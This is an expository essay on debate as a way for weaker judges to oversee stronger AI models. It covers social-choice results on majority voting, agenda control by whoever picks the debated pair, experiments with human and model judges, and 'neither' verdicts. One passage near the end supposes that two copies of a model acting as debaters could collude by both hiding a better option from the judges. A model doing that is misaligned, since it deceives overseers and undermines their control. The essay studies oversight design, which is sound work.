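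Eleven judges who must each choose a side can produce 2,048 combinations of votes. A rule can assign any of three results to each combination, so there are 3²⁰⁴⁸ possible rules, and only majority voting meets all four of these conditions.

Treating judges equally is a strong requirement when some have more at stake than others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a proof by Brighouse and Fleurbaey that weighting each vote by the voter's stake produces the greatest total benefit. Eight of the eleven judges prefer fares to housing. If each of the other three had three times as much at stake, housing would win under that weighting by nine votes to eight. Organisers would need a reliable way to measure stakes, since every judge would have a reason to exaggerate their own.

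May also suggested that a group's choices from longer lists could be built from its choices between pairs. Hansen recounts Arrow's objection that this fails when the pairwise choices form a cycle. Arrow added that several rules meet May's conditions when there are more than two options, including plurality and Borda's rule, which adds up ranks. *A Conditional Defense of Plurality Rule* (Goodin and List, 2004) extends May's theorem to plurality when the rule has only restricted information about voters' preferences. The case for majority voting with two answers is therefore much stronger than the case for any single rule with three or more.

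### The power to pick the pair

May's conditions do not cover how the two answers were chosen. In the city example, fares (A) beat housing (B) 8–3, debt repayment (C) beats fares 6–5, housing beats debt 8–3, and the smaller housing scheme (D) beats debt 8–3. Whoever picks the pair can therefore make any of the four answers win. All four votes meet May's conditions, and D's victory looks more decisive than C's.

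Picking the pair gives an official more power than setting the order of a longer series of comparisons. Under the amendment procedure, the winner has to beat the last answer it meets, so the official could get the same result by putting only those two answers to the panel. Picking the pair can also produce results that no order can. Suppose one of the three judges who rank C first came to prefer A to C and changed nothing else. A would then beat every other answer and win in every order, but an official could still get D chosen by pairing it with C. An official who picks the pair can get any answer chosen unless it loses to all the others.

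Drawing the pair at random would take this choice away from the official. But D could still win, as an earlier section showed, and someone would still have to write the list of answers to draw from.

### How experimenters chose their pairs

Experimenters have mostly made pairs by shortening multiple-choice questions. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) took four-answer questions about short stories that the judges had not read, and kept only the correct answer and the wrong one that earlier readers had most often picked as the best distractor. Human judges were right 84% of the time after debates between people, compared with 74% after questioning a single expert who argued for the wrong answer half the time.

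*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) also paired the correct answer with the best distractor, but used language models as debaters. Human judges were right 88% of the time, up from 60% when they saw only the question and the two answers. Model judges improved from 48% to 76%.

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, covered a wider range of subjects, including mathematics and logic. When a question had more than two answers, they paired the correct one with a random wrong one. Compared with letting the judge answer alone, debate helped most model judges when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not, and had mixed results otherwise. A random wrong answer is probably easier to reject than the most plausible wrong one, so the choice of pair may affect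 measured accuracy even when the pair always includes the correct answer.

The 2024 study also included a version in which one debater argued for whichever of the two answers the same model preferred when asked directly, and its opponent argued for the other. Judges rejected the model's wrong choices much more often than when it argued without an opponent, but they also rejected more of its correct ones. This is good evidence that an opponent helps judges catch a model's mistakes. It provides little evidence about the effect of controlling which two answers are debated, because the model could choose only between the two the researchers had kept.

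The *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* lists a two-choice question as a defining feature of a research agenda developed at Anthropic and New York University. It describes reducing four answers to two and says the effect is unclear. Its author guessed that keeping all four would lower accuracy but increase debate's advantage over some simpler methods, because the judge would see more arguments and learn more about the text.

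In all these experiments, the researchers already knew the correct answer, so they could include it in the pair. Outside an experiment, somebody might pick two wrong answers, and the judge would then have no correct answer to choose. If the pair includes the correct answer 70% of the time, and judges choose it 88% of the time when it is there, their overall accuracy is about 62%.

### People and models as judges in 2026

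The largest set of results for panels comes from Carro and colleagues, who studied 507 people and more than 75,000 verdicts by language models. They put together 100 pairs of statements on ten scientific and technological topics, and no specialist checked the pairs. For each pair, they took a true statement from a reliable source and wrote a false one of similar length and detail. For example, they paired the true statement that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s with the false statement that it supported exploratory research but concluded that such flights were not viable.

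Each false statement was consistent with a mistaken general belief, such as the belief that nobody had built a reliable supersonic aircraft. Roughly half the judges held the mistaken belief about their topic. The table's last column covers only people who discussed the debate before giving a final verdict.

| How people judged | Correct before | Correct after the arguments | Correct after discussion |
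|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, after questioning one adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% | – |
| Alone, after a debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | – |
| Alone, after a debate on a related question | 50.6% | 58.4% | – |
| Majority vote of three | 43.1% | 62.5% | – |
| Vote of three, weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% | – |
| Discussion among people | 52.0% | 63.0% | 62.2% |
| Discussion with two models | 50.5% | 54.3% | 57.1% |

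The improvements were statistically significant for both kinds of voting and for single judges who answered the question debated. The other improvements could be due to chance. Debate helped more than it misled. Among the single judges, 21% switched from the false statement to the true one and 4% switched the other way.

The judges' final accuracy is less impressive than their improvement suggests, because they started below 50%. After the debate, 53 of 92 (57.6%) were right, and coin tosses would do at least that well about 9% of the time. Voting raised accuracy to 62.5%, close to the 61% expected from a majority vote of three independent judges who are each right 57.6% of the time.

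The judges' initial beliefs mattered more than the debate. Groups where most members started with the correct general belief were right 83.3% of the time after voting. Groups where most started with the mistaken belief were right 41.7% of the time, up from 19.4%. Someone who could choose both the judges and the pair of answers would therefore have considerable influence over the result, even on a factual question.

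Results for single models were mixed. Without instructions about what to believe, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance. When the researchers told models to start from true or false beliefs, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro improved by seven and ten percentage points, respectively. None of three small open-weight models improved significantly, and Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5% without instructions about beliefs.

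Majority voting did little to improve the accuracy of panels of models, and weighting votes by confidence did not clearly help either. Discussion sometimes lowered accuracy. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus, their accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. When three copies discussed a debate without having to agree, the only judge with the right answer gave it up 26% of the time, while the only judge with the wrong answer corrected it 18% of the time.

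Discussion worked better on panels of seven that mixed different models, raising accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. These judges also had different personas, so the researchers could not tell whether the models or the personas made the difference. They did not test voting on mixed panels.

Carro and colleagues acknowledge that their debaters argued for fixed statements, so the results describe average performance and not the worst an adversary could achieve by choosing the claims. They left out subjective questions, for which they could not measure accuracy, and plan to study those separately. The experiments are therefore useful evidence about how panels decide factual questions between two given answers, but they do not test what happens when someone picks the pair to produce a particular result.

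### A judge who announces the rule in advance

Better judging can make a debate between two answers more reliable without reducing the power of whoever picks the answers. In *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate*, Heckett and Conitzer (2025) study how a judge who knows less than the debaters can choose between two courses of action. Before the debate, the judge publicly commits to a rule that sets each debater's chance of winning for every pair of arguments they might make. The debaters then choose their arguments at the same time, and each wants only to win.

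In one example, a politician wants to know whether raising the minimum wage has tended to help or harm productivity. Two economists argue opposite sides, and each must submit four historical examples, which the politician can check. Both can find four, so meeting this requirement does not by itself show which side has the better case. The politician can learn more by announcing an arbitrary preference, such as for countries with seven letters in their names. The economist with more examples to choose from is more likely to have some that fit.

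Suppose one side has 32 examples and the other has eight. If the politician announces a random ranking of all 40 and each economist then submits one, the side with fewer examples wins 20% of the time (8 ÷ 40). The rule is much more accurate if each economist submits a set of four, because the stronger side can make 35,960 different sets and the weaker side only 70. If the politician ranks the sets at random, the weaker side wins about 0.2% of the time.

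Heckett and Conitzer prove more general limits on the error for debaters who look alike to the judge beforehand. These limits depend on the ratio between the number of arguments available to the side that should win and the number available to the other.

- If debaters do not know which arguments their opponent has, a random ranking gives an error that shrinks in proportion to one divided by this ratio. No rule can do better in general.
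- If they do know, the smallest possible error shrinks faster than one divided by any power of the ratio. The judge marks some arguments at random as preferred, so that the weaker side has only a handful of these. The judge then decides at random which preferred argument beats which, and the stronger side will probably have one that beats all of the weaker side's.

Calculating how often a particular rule fails is fairly easy, but deciding whether there is a rule that never fails is NP-hard. Some ways of manipulating Copeland's rule are also NP-hard.

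The model assumes that the judge knows which situations are possible, how likely each is and which arguments are available in each. The error limits are useful only if the better side usually has many more arguments. This is plausible when each argument is a historical example, but less so when one decisive objection outweighs a hundred minor points.

In the model, the two courses of action are also fixed in advance. Suppose an official asks the judge to choose between repaying debt and building the smaller housing scheme. If the smaller scheme has the stronger case, a good rule will almost always select it. The full scheme may be better, but the judge cannot choose it. A more accurate judge therefore lets the official get the intended result more reliably by choosing the pair.

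### Splitting a question into yes-or-no parts

Organisers could ask the panel to accept or reject individual claims instead of comparing two policies. Someone can still reverse the panel's conclusion by changing which claims it considers. *Judgment aggregation and agenda manipulation* (Dietrich, 2016) illustrates this with the board of a central bank. The chair wants the board to conclude that prices will rise but knows that most members disagree, so the chair removes that claim and asks the board to vote on two others.

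| Board member | Will prices rise? | Will the economy grow? | If it grows, will prices rise? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | No | No | Yes |
| 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | No | Yes | Yes |

The board now accepts that the economy will grow and that growth will raise prices. Together these claims imply that prices will rise, which two of the three members reject. Every member's views are consistent. The contradiction arises because a different majority supports each claim.

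The same could happen on a debate panel. Suppose four of eleven judges think the city needs more homes and should build the proposed scheme if it does. Another four agree that the city should build the scheme if it needs more homes, but think it has enough. The other three think the city needs more homes but oppose this scheme. A direct vote rejects the scheme 7–4. If organisers split the question, the panel agrees 7–4 that the city needs more homes and 8–3 that it should build the scheme if it does. Together, those two results imply approval of a scheme the panel would have rejected in a direct vote.

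Voting on all three claims would expose the contradiction, but the panel would still have to choose which verdict to give up. Dietrich proves that no attractive rule avoids the problem in general. If changing the list of claims must never reverse a conclusion, even one that merely follows from the panel's verdicts, then for any list with more than one issue, the rule must either let one person decide everything or give the same result whatever anyone thinks.

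Dietrich also considers a weaker requirement, that changing the list never reverses a verdict on a claim that appears on both lists, or any conclusion that everybody supports. Majority voting can meet this requirement when each claim implies the next, as with "the scheme will cost at most 40 million", "at most 50 million" and "at most 60 million". The panel's verdicts then match those of the judge with the middle estimate, so they cannot contradict one another. Leaving out the 50-million claim makes the result less precise but does not reverse the other verdicts.

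This protection holds only if every claim has that form. Suppose five judges expect the scheme to cost less than 40 million, five expect more than 60 million, and one expects 50 million. The panel rejects "at most 40 million" 6–5 and accepts "at most 60 million" 6–5, which implies a cost between the two. But the same panel rejects "more than 40 million and at most 60 million" 10–1.

### Claims with denials and rival policies

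Two answers are enough only if they cover every possibility. If a claim is precise enough to be true or false, either it or its denial must be correct, so that pair always includes the right answer. But someone still chooses the claim, and can pick one that is true but misleading. The panel might correctly decide that a housing scheme will cost less than 60 million without considering whether anyone will want to live there.

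Two policies do not cover every possibility in this way. If the city rejects debt repayment, it could build the smaller housing scheme, but it could also cut fares, build the full scheme or save the money. A vote between two policies shows which one the panel prefers, but not whether the city should adopt it.

Many of the pairs in the 2026 study are also rival statements rather than a claim and its denial. In one pair, the true statement is that the Joint European Torus, a fusion experiment, produced a record 59 megajoules of energy, and the false one is that it could not generate any plasma. Both would have been false if the experiment had produced energy without setting a record. Only the researchers' knowledge of the subject guaranteed that the pair contained a true statement.

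Turning a policy into a claim does not solve the problem either. Organisers could ask whether cutting fares is the best of the four uses of the surplus, then ask the same about each of the other three. If each judge says yes only to their own first choice, the panel rejects fares 6–5, housing 8–3, debt repayment 8–3 and the smaller scheme 11–0. The panel has then rejected every policy, even though each claim and its denial cover every possibility and all the judges agree that one of the four must be best.

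Two fixed answers therefore leave out no possible answer when they are a claim and its denial and the city wants to know whether that claim is true. But if the city wants to know what to do, fixing the answers in advance gives agenda control to whoever chooses them.

### A verdict of "neither"

Letting judges answer "neither" might weaken that control, depending on when judges use it and how organisers count the votes. Suppose each judge votes for their favourite of the four policies if it is in the pair and for "neither" otherwise, and the option with the most votes wins.

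| Pair | Winner without "neither" | Votes with "neither" | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | A, 8–3 | A 5, B 3, neither 3 | A |
| A and C | C, 6–5 | A 5, C 3, neither 3 | A |
| A and D | A, 8–3 | A 5, D 0, neither 6 | Neither |
| B and C | B, 8–3 | B 3, C 3, neither 5 | Neither |
| B and D | B, 11–0 | B 3, D 0, neither 8 | Neither |
| C and D | D, 8–3 | C 3, D 0, neither 8 | Neither |

The smaller housing scheme can no longer win, which is an improvement. But "neither" also changes the verdict between fares and debt. The three judges who favour housing rank fares last, yet fares win because those judges vote for "neither" instead of debt. They would do better to vote for debt, so having "neither" as a third option again gives judges a reason to misreport.

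Organisers could keep each vote between two options by splitting the decision into steps. The panel would first choose from the pair, then either accept the winner or reopen the question. Suppose everyone expects a reopened question to end with fares, as it does under ranked pairs when all four answers are on the list. The panel would then reopen the question after choosing either housing scheme, because eight judges prefer fares to each. It would accept debt, which six judges prefer to fares. If judges vote sincerely in the first round, the official can get only fares or debt chosen. This protection depends on the full list of answers, and so on whoever writes it.

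Requiring a large majority for either answer, and returning "neither" otherwise, is a poor way to detect a bad pair. A threshold of eight votes would block debt's 6–5 win over fares but allow D's 8–3 win over debt. A threshold of nine would stop D, but then only the pair of housing schemes would produce a winner. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that such rules break May's condition of positive responsiveness, since a vote that creates a narrow majority may leave the result unchanged.

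"Neither" can also mean that the debate did not settle the question. The *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* describes a plan to leave a debate undecided if neither side makes a complete and convincing case, though in its experiments the judge always chose one of the two answers. The 2026 results from Carro and colleagues suggest that leaving some debates undecided might improve accuracy. Counting only human verdicts given with at least 85% confidence raised accuracy from 61.3% to 75.0%, but left only 27.6% of the verdicts. This shows that confidence helps to identify reliable choices. It does not show whether judges can tell when both answers are wrong, because every pair contained the true statement.

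Allowing a verdict of "neither" could also change what debaters reveal. In a debate between repaying debt and building the smaller scheme, the debater for debt expects to lose 8–3. If "neither" counts as a draw, that debater gains by telling the judges that the city could build the full scheme instead, so the judges might learn of the missing answer even from a debater with no interest in housing. But the same reward could encourage a losing debater to confuse the judges or invent an attractive alternative. And if the debaters were two copies of a model that both wanted the smaller scheme, they might never mention the full one.

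Researchers could test this with the multiple-choice questions they already use by giving some judges the correct answer and a wrong one, giving others two wrong answers, and allowing both groups to say "neither". They would measure how much more often judges say "neither" when the correct answer is missing. For questions such as the city budget, researchers could instead ask judges to rank all the policies beforehand, then see whether a panel shown only debt and the smaller scheme asks for another policy.
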